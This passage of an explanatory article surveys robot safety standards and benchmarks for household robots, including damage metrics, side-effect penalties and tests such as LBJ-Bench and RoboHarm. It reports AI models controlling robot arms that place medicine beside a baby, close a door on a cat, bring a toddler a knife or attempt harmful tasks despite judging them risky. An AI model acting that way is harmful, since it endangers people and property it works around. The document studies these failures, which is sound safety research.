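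The draft fills a gap between existing standards. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around.

ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It therefore doesn't apply to homes, hospitals or shops open to customers, or to the kitchen robot. The draft also excludes robots that a person steers by remote control, which matters because some companies rely on remote operators for tasks their robots can't yet do alone.

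For household and other non-industrial robots, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots and requires makers to minimise the risk of overturning and falling. But according to Prather and Keller, it relies on stability standards for wheelchairs, which don't address a machine that balances itself or changes its footing as it moves. Makers of walking household robots therefore currently have no suitable test for this general requirement.

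By mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 had reached stage 30.20, where the committee reviews a first full draft. The standard still has to pass a wider vote and receive final approval. In August, *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) noted that no dedicated safety standard for these machines had been published. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 and should take three years.

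That suggests the standard will be published around July 2028. In October 2026, Koetsier expected humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028 (*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, 2026). If both dates hold, the first robots will work beside people a few months before the standard exists, and their makers will have to justify that decision themselves.

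### China's first six standards

China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements; one of these is general, and the others cover perception, planning, motion control and manipulation. The sixth specifies a simulation platform on which different companies can run the same tests. 鄂磊, the head of standards at the Beijing organisation that led the work on motion control, explains the figures in *Beijing Daily*'s *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

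| Quantity | Figure in the standards |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | 0.5 m/s at most (advised) |
| Update of the robot's own body state | At least 200 times a second |
| Time to calculate a whole-body motion | 20 ms at most |
| Control cycle of each joint | 1 ms at most (advised) |
| Stable walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | Able to reach at least 1 m/s |

In the pendulum model, an uncorrected lean grows by about 7% in 20 ms, which the next movement can easily correct. If the calculation took 200 ms, the lean would nearly double before the robot responded. 鄂磊 says that a humanoid with an update rate below 200 Hz can barely move or moves awkwardly. A robot must therefore meet these figures to walk at all, so meeting them doesn't show that it rarely falls.

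The recommended speed is the figure most directly connected with safety. *Beijing Daily* calls it both a "red line" and a recommendation. At 0.5 m/s, a 70 kg robot has about 9 J of kinetic energy and can stop by putting a foot 15 cm ahead instead of 30 cm. A slow robot therefore hits people less hard and recovers its balance more easily. But if it falls, it still releases about 620 J, almost as much as a fast one.

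None of the figures that 鄂磊 explains limits how often a robot may fall or covers how it should come down. 鄂磊 describes them as minimum requirements. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write further standards by 2028, with safety governance among the topics.

### Incidents and lawsuits

There is little public record of harm by humanoids. According to Humanoid.guide's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that humanoid makers knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids. The same report mentions a robot that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. These incidents show that a robot moved when or where it shouldn't have, but not whether the sensors, the software or the operators were at fault.

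The makers' statement is also weak evidence of safety, because many humanoids have worked behind barriers and companies benefit from a clean record. A record comparable to the crash reports for self-driving cars would have to include falls that hurt nobody, since many of these may happen before the first serious injury.

One lawsuit raises concerns about robots' strength rather than their balance. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a US federal court in California. According to CNBC's report on the complaint, Gruendel alleges that Figure fired Gruendel for raising safety concerns, including a warning that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it fired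 Gruendel for poor performance. Neither account is a court finding, and because the case is about why Gruendel lost the job, a court could decide it without ruling on how dangerous the robots are.

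## Damage to objects and surroundings during permitted tasks

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide to writing safety into standards, counts damage to property as harm. By that definition, a Figure AI robot did harm if it cut a gash in a refrigerator door, as Gruendel's complaint alleges, even though it injured nobody. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) based its list of household hazards for testing robots on two narrower documents, a British housing standard and a child-safety guide. Both listed only causes of injury to people, so the paper took hazards to property from home-insurance surveys.

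A robot can damage objects and its surroundings during reasonable tasks, such as putting away a glass, wiping a counter or heating soup. There is a safe way to do each of these, and a robot that refused them would be useless. Safety depends on whether it can do them without breaking, spilling, burning or contaminating anything.

A self-driving car has few ways to damage property other than hitting it, so avoiding collisions prevents almost all such damage. A household robot pours liquids, lights burners and opens taps as part of its job, so it can ruin a meal or a laptop without touching anything it wasn't supposed to touch. Sinha and colleagues mention burnt food and a piece of plastic left on a stove.

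### How the damage happens

Force is the most familiar cause of damage. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for robot simulators that estimates damage. The add-on splits the forces on an object into a part along the object's acceleration and a part across it. The first part is large when something hits the object or the object lands on the floor, and the second is large when the robot squeezes the object or presses it against a wall. Each object has its own weights for the two parts, because some objects, such as paper cups, survive a fall better than a squeeze.

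The add-on treats force, heat and liquid in the same way. Every object starts with a "health" of 100, and in each time step it loses

*d* = *r* · max(*q* − *L*, 0),

where *q* is the force, the temperature or the amount of liquid touching the object, *L* is the limit it tolerates and *r* is how quickly it suffers above that limit. Damage adds up, so a toy that is 20 degrees too hot for one minute loses as much health as one that is 10 degrees too hot for two. Real plastic doesn't melt so neatly, and Balaji and colleagues call their formulas approximations. People also have to set *L* and *r* for each object by hand.

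| Mechanism | Quantity to limit | Can a robot measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much force (a pan cracks the hob) | Force and pressure on the object | Yes, with sensors in the wrist or fingers, but they don't show how much the object can take |
| Disturbing nearby objects (an arm tips over a bottle) | Movement and tilt of each object | Yes, with cameras, while the object is in view |
| Heat (plastic softens beside a burner) | Surface temperature, and time above the limit | Partly; infrared cameras misread shiny metal |
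| Liquid and electricity (water reaches a laptop) | Liquid outside its container, with none on electronics | Poorly; small spills of clear water are hard to see |
| Omission (a burner stays on) | Time that the appliance runs unattended | Yes, if the robot can see the control or the appliance reports its state |
| Delayed harm (a plastic spatula sits in a cold oven) | None at the time; only a rule about what may go where | Only by recognising objects and remembering where they are |

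Limits on motion don't help with the last two rows. When a robot leaves a burner on, the harm comes from its failure to turn the burner off.

Contamination is also hard to sense, because ordinary robot sensors can't detect bacteria on a bowl. The robot has to remember what it has touched. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that a gripper that has touched raw food must not touch anything clean until it has been washed. The gripper may look the same before and after it touches raw food, so a model that decides only from the current camera image can't follow this rule.

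Huang and colleagues check their rules in simulators, which provide the exact position of every object. On a real robot, they say, the same checks would need force and contact sensors to detect collisions and grasps, tracking to tell whether an object is inside its container, and object recognition to tell whether it is fragile or raw. Errors in any of these would make the checks less reliable.

### Stating what to protect

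The simplest protection is a no-go zone. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires that the space occupied by the robot and anything it holds never overlap with an obstacle. The held object matters because a pan handle can knock a vase off a shelf even when the arm stays well clear of the vase. Objects the robot has to handle each need a force limit instead, like the *L* in the damage formula.

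Some rules concern the order of events. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, write theirs in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. For a robot that has to close a jar before lifting it, the rule is

on(jar, table) **W** closed(jar).

The operator **W** ("weak until") means the jar must stay on the table unless and until it is closed. A second rule requires the jar to be intact at all times, which Peng and colleagues define as neither dropped nor tilted beyond a limit. The limit is 15° for containers holding liquid and 30° or 45° for most other things. A computer can check this easily, but a glass that cracks and stays upright still counts as intact.

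*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attaches conditions to individual steps. A plate must be clean before the robot puts an apple on it, and a robot that turns on a stove must later turn it off. Checking only the final state would miss a robot that put the apple on a dirty plate and then wiped the plate.

### "Leave everything else as it was"

Nobody can write a rule for every object in a kitchen, so it is tempting to use a single general one: do the task and leave everything else as it was. AI safety researchers worked on this idea years before robots ran on VLAs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward,

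reward − *λD*(*s*, *s*′),

where *D* measures how much the present state *s* differs from a baseline state *s*′, and *λ* sets how much that difference matters.

The baseline *s*′ is difficult to choose. If it is the state of the room at the start, the robot has a reason to undo other people's changes, for example by relighting a burner that the cook has just turned off. If it is instead the state the room would be in had the robot done nothing, a robot whose task is to catch a falling vase can reduce its penalty by catching the vase and then breaking it, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues analysed both problems in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).

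The measure *D* is no easier to define. If it counts every change equally, moving ten spoons counts as worse than wetting one laptop. Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising the robot for making states unreachable, since it can put a spoon back but can't mend a vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli instead penalised changes in the robot's ability to achieve other goals (*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, 2020). Researchers tested these methods mostly in small grid worlds. A kitchen has far too many states to compare, and cooking often involves irreversible changes that the user wants.

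Recent robot tests have replaced the general measure with lists of objects and physical limits. *RoboPRO* (2026) measures how much objects outside the task change and how hard the arm presses on its surroundings. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) converts excessive force, displacement, tilt and torque to a common scale of severity. Huang and colleagues attached 60 properties, such as "fragile" and "microwavable", to 262 kinds of objects and fixtures, so that one rule could cover every fragile object instead of each needing its own.

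These measures are much easier to use, but they cover only what someone thought to include. A robot that pushed a half-finished jigsaw into a heap while wiping a table would anger the owner, but every piece would keep its full health of 100 because none was damaged.

### Finishing the task and doing it safely

Most robot tests record only whether the robot finished the task, which can hide damage. *SafeCasa* (2026) points out that an object that falls from the gripper can count as a success if it lands in the target area. Balaji and colleagues therefore measured both completion and damage for GR00T, NVIDIA's VLA, without training it further on their tasks. The table shows five of the eight tasks they report.

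| Task in simulation | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a cupboard-style single door | 92% | 32% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

The second column counts any damage at all, so it depends heavily on the limits people set for each object. Some of these runs may have exceeded a limit without leaving a mark an owner would notice. Even so, a reader who saw only the completion rates would have thought GR00T was nearly ready to operate a microwave.

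*LIBERO-Safety* tests whether robots avoid obstacles. It has 75 tasks, 60 of which test motion, including reaching through clutter and around a human hand holding something. Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on up to 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and ended a run as soon as the robot broke a safety rule. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 performed best overall. On tables with stationary clutter, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs and collided in 2.7%. In most of the other runs, it failed without hitting anything, typically because it hesitated, swerved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object.

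More demonstrations of the same kind reduced collisions only slightly, if at all. In the hardest tasks with a hand in the way, Cui and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500, and the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. With five tasks, ten trials and three repetitions, that would be four fewer collisions in 150 runs, which could be chance. A conventional motion planner that knew the exact position of everything had no collisions and succeeded 87% of the time, so the tasks are mostly feasible.

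*IS-Bench* tests planning, not motor control. In its 161 household scenarios, a vision-language model chooses from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cabinet or placing one object on another, and sees new images after each action. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% of the safety conditions that apply after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but 30.3% of those that apply before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out what to do after a risky step from the list of its own actions, but must look closely at the scene to work out what to do before one.

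Telling GPT-4o to list the dangers before planning didn't raise its rate of safe success, and its overall success fell to 53.8%. When Lu and colleagues gave it the exact safety conditions, it completed 67.5% of the tasks safely. GPT-4o could therefore follow most of the rules when given them, but often failed to identify them itself. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better. *IS-Bench* also doesn't measure spills or breakages from clumsy movements, because it uses ready-made skills. *SafeStage* (2026) is a newer attempt to test a robot's safety before, during and after manipulation.

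### Care or inability

A robot that never moves breaks nothing. Low damage is evidence of care only if the robot actually does something, and *ManiGuard* is designed to separate the two. Its 200 tasks include taking a cup from among other tableware, putting things into a drawer and closing a jar before lifting it. Peng and colleagues ran each in a standard version and four variations. They count a robot as engaged once it touches an object that belongs to the task. The share of all runs in which it breaks a rule is then

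share of runs engaged × share of engaged runs with a violation.

Before further training, the three VLAs that Peng and colleagues could test kept to the rules in 78% to 83% of standard runs but completed the task in at most 1.8% of them. In half to four-fifths of their safe runs, they never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues then trained the models further on demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule.

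| π0.5 on the standard tasks | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Touched a relevant object | 41% | 84% |
| Broke a rule, all runs | 22.3% | 17.5% |
| Broke a rule, engaged runs only | 54% | 21% |
| Completed the task safely | Near zero | 29.8% |

The third row is the best measure of care, and it improved greatly. For π0, an older model from the same company, the rate in engaged runs also fell, but the rate in all runs rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because the robot touched things far more often. Judged by the overall rate alone, π0 would seem to have become less careful after the training. Chang and colleagues also saw harm rise with ability, though in tasks that cannot be completed safely.

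Even after training, each model broke a rule in 6% to 21% of its successful runs. Stating the rule in the instruction didn't reliably help. When Peng and colleagues trained and tested π0.5 with the rule in plain English, its share of safe engaged runs rose from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% on tasks with stacked objects.

Another way to test for care is to remove the danger and see whether the behaviour changes. When Cui and colleagues took all the obstacles off the table, π0.5 stopped making detours and went straight to its target, so it had been responding to the obstacles and not just repeating a path from its training. The experiment was small and covered one model, but it is more informative about care than a low collision rate.

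It is less clear whether more capable models are safer. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on 90 tasks and divided the number of violations by the number of occasions, such as a grasp or a release, when one could have occurred. On the simpler set of tasks, models that succeeded more often had fewer violations per occasion, with a correlation of −0.99. On the more complex kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, but with only five models this isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't support their remark that the most capable models are often the least safe.

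The result for longer tasks looks more worrying, because violations rose from about 3 per 100 occasions in the shortest kitchen tasks to 7.5 per 100 in the longest. At the higher rate, a chore with 20 such occasions would go without a violation only about one time in five, assuming violations are independent.

All of these figures come from simulation. Peng and colleagues repeated some tasks with three of the models on a real Franka arm, with 30 runs in each of 12 conditions. The simulated rate of safe success correlated strongly with the real rate (0.88), but the simulated rate of violations barely did (0.09). The scenes matched only approximately, and a person judged the real runs while software judged the simulated ones, which may explain part of the gap. For now, a maker can use these simulators to compare models, but not to estimate how often a robot will break things in a home.

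### A full glass and a laptop

Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot to carry a glass of water past an open laptop. The hazard is that water could reach the keyboard if the robot spills it, drops the glass or tips it over. To make this measurable, we can specify a glass 12 cm tall with an inner radius of 3 cm, holding 300 ml of water that comes to 5 mm below the rim.

The water spills if its surface rises 5 mm at one edge. Tilting the glass slowly spills it at about 9.5°, so *ManiGuard*'s limit of 15° is too lenient for a glass this full. Accelerating the glass sideways spills it at 9.8 × 0.5 / 3 = 1.6 m/s². A protective stop from 0.5 m/s in 0.3 s, as in the earlier hot oil example, would be just enough to spill it. If the robot keeps the tilt below 2°, about 4 mm of the margin remains, which allows 1.3 m/s². Water swings up to twice as high after a sudden start as under steady acceleration,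 so a sensible limit is about half that, or 0.6 m/s².

The robot may still drop the glass. If it carries the glass 20 cm above the table at 0.5 m/s, a dropped glass travels 10 cm before landing. It can then fall over, which adds 12 cm, and 300 ml of water in a puddle 3 mm deep spreads about 18 cm in every direction. That makes 40 cm in the worst case. The requirements are therefore:

- no water reaches the laptop;
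- the glass tilts by at most 2° and accelerates sideways at no more than 0.6 m/s²;
- the glass stays at least 40 cm from the laptop, measured along the table;
- the robot lets go only when the glass is standing upright on a surface.

If the table is too small for this, the robot can pour out some of the water or ask somebody to move the laptop. The second and third requirements are fairly easy to monitor with joint sensors and a camera, as long as the glass doesn't slip in the gripper. A small spill is harder to detect because losing 5 ml makes the glass only 0.05 N lighter, and accelerating a half-kilogram glass at 0.1 m/s² produces the same force. The robot can weigh the glass reliably only while holding it still.

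For the test, a maker could replace the laptop with a dummy covered in paper that changes colour when wet. The testers would vary the water level and the dummy's position, sometimes wet the outside of the glass, and trigger protective stops at random moments. They should count only the runs in which the robot lifts the glass, and report separately how often it completes the task. By the rule of three, 300 lifts that all leave the dummy dry would show with 95% confidence that the robot wets the laptop in fewer than 1% of lifts under these conditions. Ten such lifts would show only that the rate is below 26%.

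Simulation results on carrying liquids are encouraging but not conclusive. *ManiGuard* includes 26 tasks in which the robot carries a container of liquid among other tableware, and no model broke a rule in the standard versions. But its rule against spilling allows a loss of up to 15% of the liquid, which for a 300 ml glass is 45 ml, enough to ruin a laptop. In *OopsieVerse*, a penalty for damage during training raised the safe success rate from 20% to 100% on a task that involved moving a cup of water.

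Balaji and colleagues also tested similar tasks on a real Franka arm, which had to pour water near a laptop and put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile things. A model trained on ordinary demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 runs. A second model, trained without any demonstration in which an object lost more than 5 points of health, behaved unsafely in 3 of 20 and completed slightly more of the tasks. With so few runs, the second model's true rate of unsafe behavior could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, but the improvement is too large to be chance. However, both models received the objects' positions as numbers, so the trial didn't test whether a robot would detect the laptop.

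## Recognising dangerous instructions and dangerous scenes

Some tasks are dangerous however carefully a robot does them, such as laying a cloth over a lit burner. The robot has to recognise these tasks and not do them. Others, such as carrying a full glass past a laptop, are safe if the robot moves gently and keeps its distance.

Three different instructions can cause the same kitchen fire. The danger is clear from the wording if a robot is told to lay a cloth over a burning gas flame. It is only implied in "lay the cloth on the burner", which is harmless when the gas is off. "Turn on the burner" is an ordinary request to a cooking robot, but it also starts a fire if a cloth is already lying on the burner, and that danger is visible only in the scene.

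Software that reads only the instruction could catch one that mentions a burning flame. For "lay the cloth on the burner", the robot has to look at the burner to see whether it is lit. "Turn on the burner" is harder, because the robot has to notice a hazard that the instruction doesn't mention. Sometimes even looking carefully isn't enough, for example when a guest has a peanut allergy.

A list of forbidden instructions would be very long. A kitchen with 200 movable objects and 50 places to put them allows 10,000 instructions of the form "put this there". Most are harmless, and the dangerous ones combine things that are harmless separately, such as a phone and a hob.

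### Why a car's passenger rarely poses this problem

Almost every request a passenger makes of a driverless taxi is a destination, and the software decides how to drive there, following the same traffic rules on every trip. If a passenger tells the car to run a red light, the software doesn't need to assess the danger, because its rules forbid running red lights whoever asks.

A few instructions to a self-driving car are dangerous. A passenger may want to get out in a live lane, or insist on finishing the trip while showing signs of a stroke. There are few enough of these cases for engineers to work through most of them in advance. The car also has to recognise dangerous scenes, such as a child running after a ball, whatever destination it is given.

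A robot maker could imitate self-driving taxis by offering a short menu of approved tasks. That would remove the instructions that explicitly state a harm and many of those that hint at one. It wouldn't remove instructions that are dangerous only in certain scenes. "Close the microwave" would surely be on the menu, but following it could injure a cat that is in the way of the door.

### Judging danger in words and pictures

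The original version of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks tested whether a model can judge if a situation or instruction is dangerous. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) drew on hospital injury reports and real scenes, and used text and image generators to produce about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They also generated "constitutions" from the data, which are plain-language rules that steer a robot's behaviour. The highest alignment rate, 84.3%, came from using generated rules rather than human-written rules or none.

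Rules of this kind are useful because an owner or regulator can read and change them. But an alignment rate of 84.3% means that about one judgement in six is wrong, and a single percentage doesn't show whether those errors would let a fire start or needlessly stop the robot from boiling an egg.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a much smaller but more carefully checked benchmark. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images, each paired with a physical limit of the robot. The scenarios and videos are based on real injuries that about 100 American hospitals recorded in 2023. In one case, a three-year-old had taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, and work out how a proposed action would change the risk.

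The leading models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, named the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions. The top score was 74% for judging how an action would affect the risk and 66% for judging how severe a resulting injury might be. These lower scores matter more for robots because a robot has to make this kind of judgement before it acts.

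Accuracy also fell when dangers were shown on video instead of described in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Jindal and colleagues asked the models to identify the last moment in each video when a humanoid could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking briskly covers 1.2 m in that time, more than the protective distance calculated earlier for a robot arm.

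The images tested whether a model could apply a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20 kg" to what they showed. When asked to point at suitable objects, the models pointed at forbidden ones in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More computation before answering and further training on examples of reasoning about such limits both reduced the errors.

All of these models are more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic together with Gemini Robotics ER 2, the VLM that directs a robot by calling tools. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tasks are closer to a robot's real work than naming an injury. Google DeepMind's announcements give no scores for the benchmark and leave the details to a separate safety report, but Hansen and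 Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and at detecting people nearby. It halted a humanoid when somebody came close and had it resume work once the area was clear.

Google DeepMind is more cautious in its model card. It tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including anywhere that safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A kitchen with a lit burner seems to fit that description.

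Deliberate misuse is a separate problem. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, for this problem, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

### LBJ-Bench: the same models in control of an arm

The first two ASIMOV benchmarks grade answers, so they can't show what a model does when it controls a robot. *Look Before You Jump In*, the November 2026 paper by Chang and colleagues, tests both a model's answers and its behaviour when controlling a robot. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones, all on a simulated kitchen table with one robot arm. In 27 of the hazardous scenes the original instruction states the harm, in 30 it hints at it, and in 34 only the image shows it. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely. The safe scenes involve similar actions with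 nothing at risk, such as closing a microwave when the doorway is clear.

Twelve VLMs each controlled the arm by choosing from a few commands, such as picking up an object at a point in the image, moving the gripper or refusing the task. They received new images after every reply. Their general instructions didn't mention safety. The instructions did say that everything in the images was real, because without that sentence the models often called the baby in the scene a doll and carried on with the task.

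Software checked the simulation after every step and recorded harm if the dangerous state occurred, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner, even if the model refused afterwards. Three people watched 100 of the runs, and their majority judgement matched the software's on 98.

In a separate test, the same models saw the same images and instructions but only had to say whether carrying out each instruction would pose a safety risk.

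| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm | Completed the safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 31% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78% | 11% | 54% | 83% |
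| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 8% | 70% | 78% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 7% | 67% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48% | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94% | 0% | 16% | 33% |

Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky, yet only two refused in more than 70% of the runs. The last three models in the table caused little harm mainly because they could rarely do anything. Among the eight models that completed at least two-thirds of the safe tasks, harm rates ranged from 24% to 70%, so ability doesn't explain the difference. Price doesn't explain it either, since Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, refused about as often as GPT-6 Astra.

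The models did worst when only the scene showed the danger. Across all models, 49.7% of those runs caused harm, compared with 34.4% when the instruction hinted at the harm and 25.2% when the instruction stated it. These figures come from three reworded versions of each instruction, which sometimes revealed less than the original. But the overall harm rate was almost the same with the original instructions (37.5%) as with the reworded ones (37.4%).

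"Close the microwave" shows that a model can recognise a danger and still cause harm. When asked, GPT-6 Astra identified closing the door near a cat as risky. When it controlled the robot arm, its plan was to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the animal.

### Medicine beside the baby

Harm rates differ greatly between kinds of hazard, which the average does not show. The table shows the results for all twelve models and, in the last column, for Claude Fable 5.2 alone.

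| Hazard and example | Scenes | Refused | Caused harm | Harm, Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (tissue box on a lit burner) | 11 | 27% | 28% | 18% |
| Heat contact (hot pan on a hand) | 16 | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| Collision and falls (door closes on a kitten) | 19 | 33% | 30% | 0% |
| Electrical (screwdriver in an outlet) | 10 | 55% | 9% | 0% |
| Poisoning (medicine beside a baby or food) | 25 | 7% | 61% | 75% |
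| Property damage (hot pan on a laptop) | 10 | 19% | 44% | 30% |

In three-quarters of the poisoning runs, Fable 5.2 left medicine or a cleaning product where it shouldn't be. These 56 runs made up most of its 71 harmful runs. It never burned anybody, shut a door on anybody or put metal in an outlet. Without the poisoning scenes, its harm rate would fall from 26% to about 8%. GPT-6 Astra's would fall from 39% to 18%, because it caused harm in 95% of the poisoning runs.

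How worrying the best models' results are therefore depends largely on how dangerous one considers a closed medicine bottle within 10 cm of a baby. Many careful people have briefly put one there, but three annotators separately judged that each of these instructions would put somebody or something in danger. Jindal and colleagues also list poisoning among the leading causes of preventable deaths at home in the United States, and a robot might leave a bottle beside a baby while tidying up. The figure for electrical hazards is low partly because the models rarely managed to get the tip of a tool into the slot.

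### Why a model acts against its own judgement

Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 harmful runs by the short comments the models wrote after choosing their actions. In 48.7% of runs, the comment did not mention the victim or the hazard. In 26.2%, it mentioned them, often only as a place to put something, but did not indicate any danger. In 16.3%, it acknowledged a danger, but the model had chosen the harmful action anyway. In 8.7%, it described the scene incorrectly, for example by treating a lit stove as off.

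These comments suggest that the models fail for different reasons, although a model may detect a hazard without writing it down. GPT-6 Luna missed the hazard in 60% of its harmful runs, so a reminder to check for hazards might help. Fable 5.2 identified a danger in 68% of its harmful runs and tried to work around it. For example, it avoided hitting a baby but placed medicine next to the baby, who could have swallowed it.

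Adding a reminder to the instructions that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings helped somewhat. Refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6%, and harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. Having the models write brief reasoning before acting made almost no difference; harm was 41.0% with the reasoning and 39.5% without it. In ASIMOV-2.0, by contrast, more computation reduced errors. Chang and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so much longer reasoning might still help.

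The wording of the question may also explain part of the gap between judging and acting, because asking whether an instruction is risky prompts the model to look for a risk. The researchers asked only about hazardous instructions, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 99% may therefore reflect good judgement or a tendency to answer "yes". The gap would be easier to interpret if the models had also judged the safe scenes.

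Other tests have found something similar, though, so the result is unlikely to be just an artefact of the question. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. In written versions, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. But when the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures and warn that these aren't real-world rates. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the same tendency more generally, with refusals weakening as a model's output gets closer to motor commands.

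Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models that fail to understand their surroundings, but outright misreadings were the rarest kind of failure in LBJ-Bench. This may be because every hazard in LBJ-Bench is in view of the main camera from the start, whereas a robot walking around a house may not see every hazard immediately.

AI models have also refused few dangerous instructions when controlling real robot arms. Robocurve, which tests AI models on robots, published a benchmark called RoboHarm in September 2026. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three AI models controlled real two-armed robots in 300 trials of five hazardous tasks and explicitly refused only 22 times. One model accounted for 20 of those refusals, all on the same task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused the task every time and almost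 never refused any other. The attempt rate in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) is hard to reconcile with 22 refusals in 300 trials, unless some robots began the task before refusing.

One of the RoboHarm tasks was to stab a baby doll. Nobody can run such a test with a real baby, but a model that recognises a doll may reasonably conclude that stabbing it hurts no one. LBJ-Bench deals with this by telling the models that everything is real, though a capable model may not believe it. As models' perception improves, it will be harder to know whether a model that fails the test is indifferent to harming a baby or has correctly recognised a doll.

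Nothing in LBJ-Bench's simulator burns or breaks, so the benchmark measures whether the robot creates a dangerous arrangement, not whether harm follows. Each scene has a single starting position, and each model ran once per instruction, so a difference of two or three percentage points between models means little. The models also had no command for asking a question or waiting until the cat had moved, as a sensible person would.

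In 88% of the runs in which a model refused because of the danger, it did so in its first reply, before the arm had moved. A robot that starts a dangerous task is therefore unlikely to refuse partway through, at least under these conditions.

### Models that can't say no

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only motions, so the closest it can get to refusing is staying still. In LBJ-Bench, Chang and colleagues counted a VLA as inactive if its gripper stayed within 3 cm of the start and touched nothing. Of the eight VLAs tested, only the original OpenVLA was ever inactive, in 4.4% of hazardous runs. It also completed none of the safe tasks, so its inactivity was probably not due to caution.

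Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 19% of the safe tasks and caused harm in 19% of the hazardous runs. After further training on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, it completed 39% of the safe tasks and caused harm in 35% of the hazardous runs. A version trained on collision-free demonstrations for *LIBERO-Safety* did no better, completing 25% of the safe tasks and causing harm in 21% of the hazardous runs. Training a robot to avoid obstacles evidently doesn't teach it to recognise harmful tasks.

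Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, found the same pattern with a method that separates judgement from ability more cleanly. They built pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement but differ in what the robot handles or where it places the object. For example, the robot hands a baby a toy in one task and a knife in the other. If the robot can do the harmless task but not the dangerous one, clumsiness is unlikely to explain the failure.

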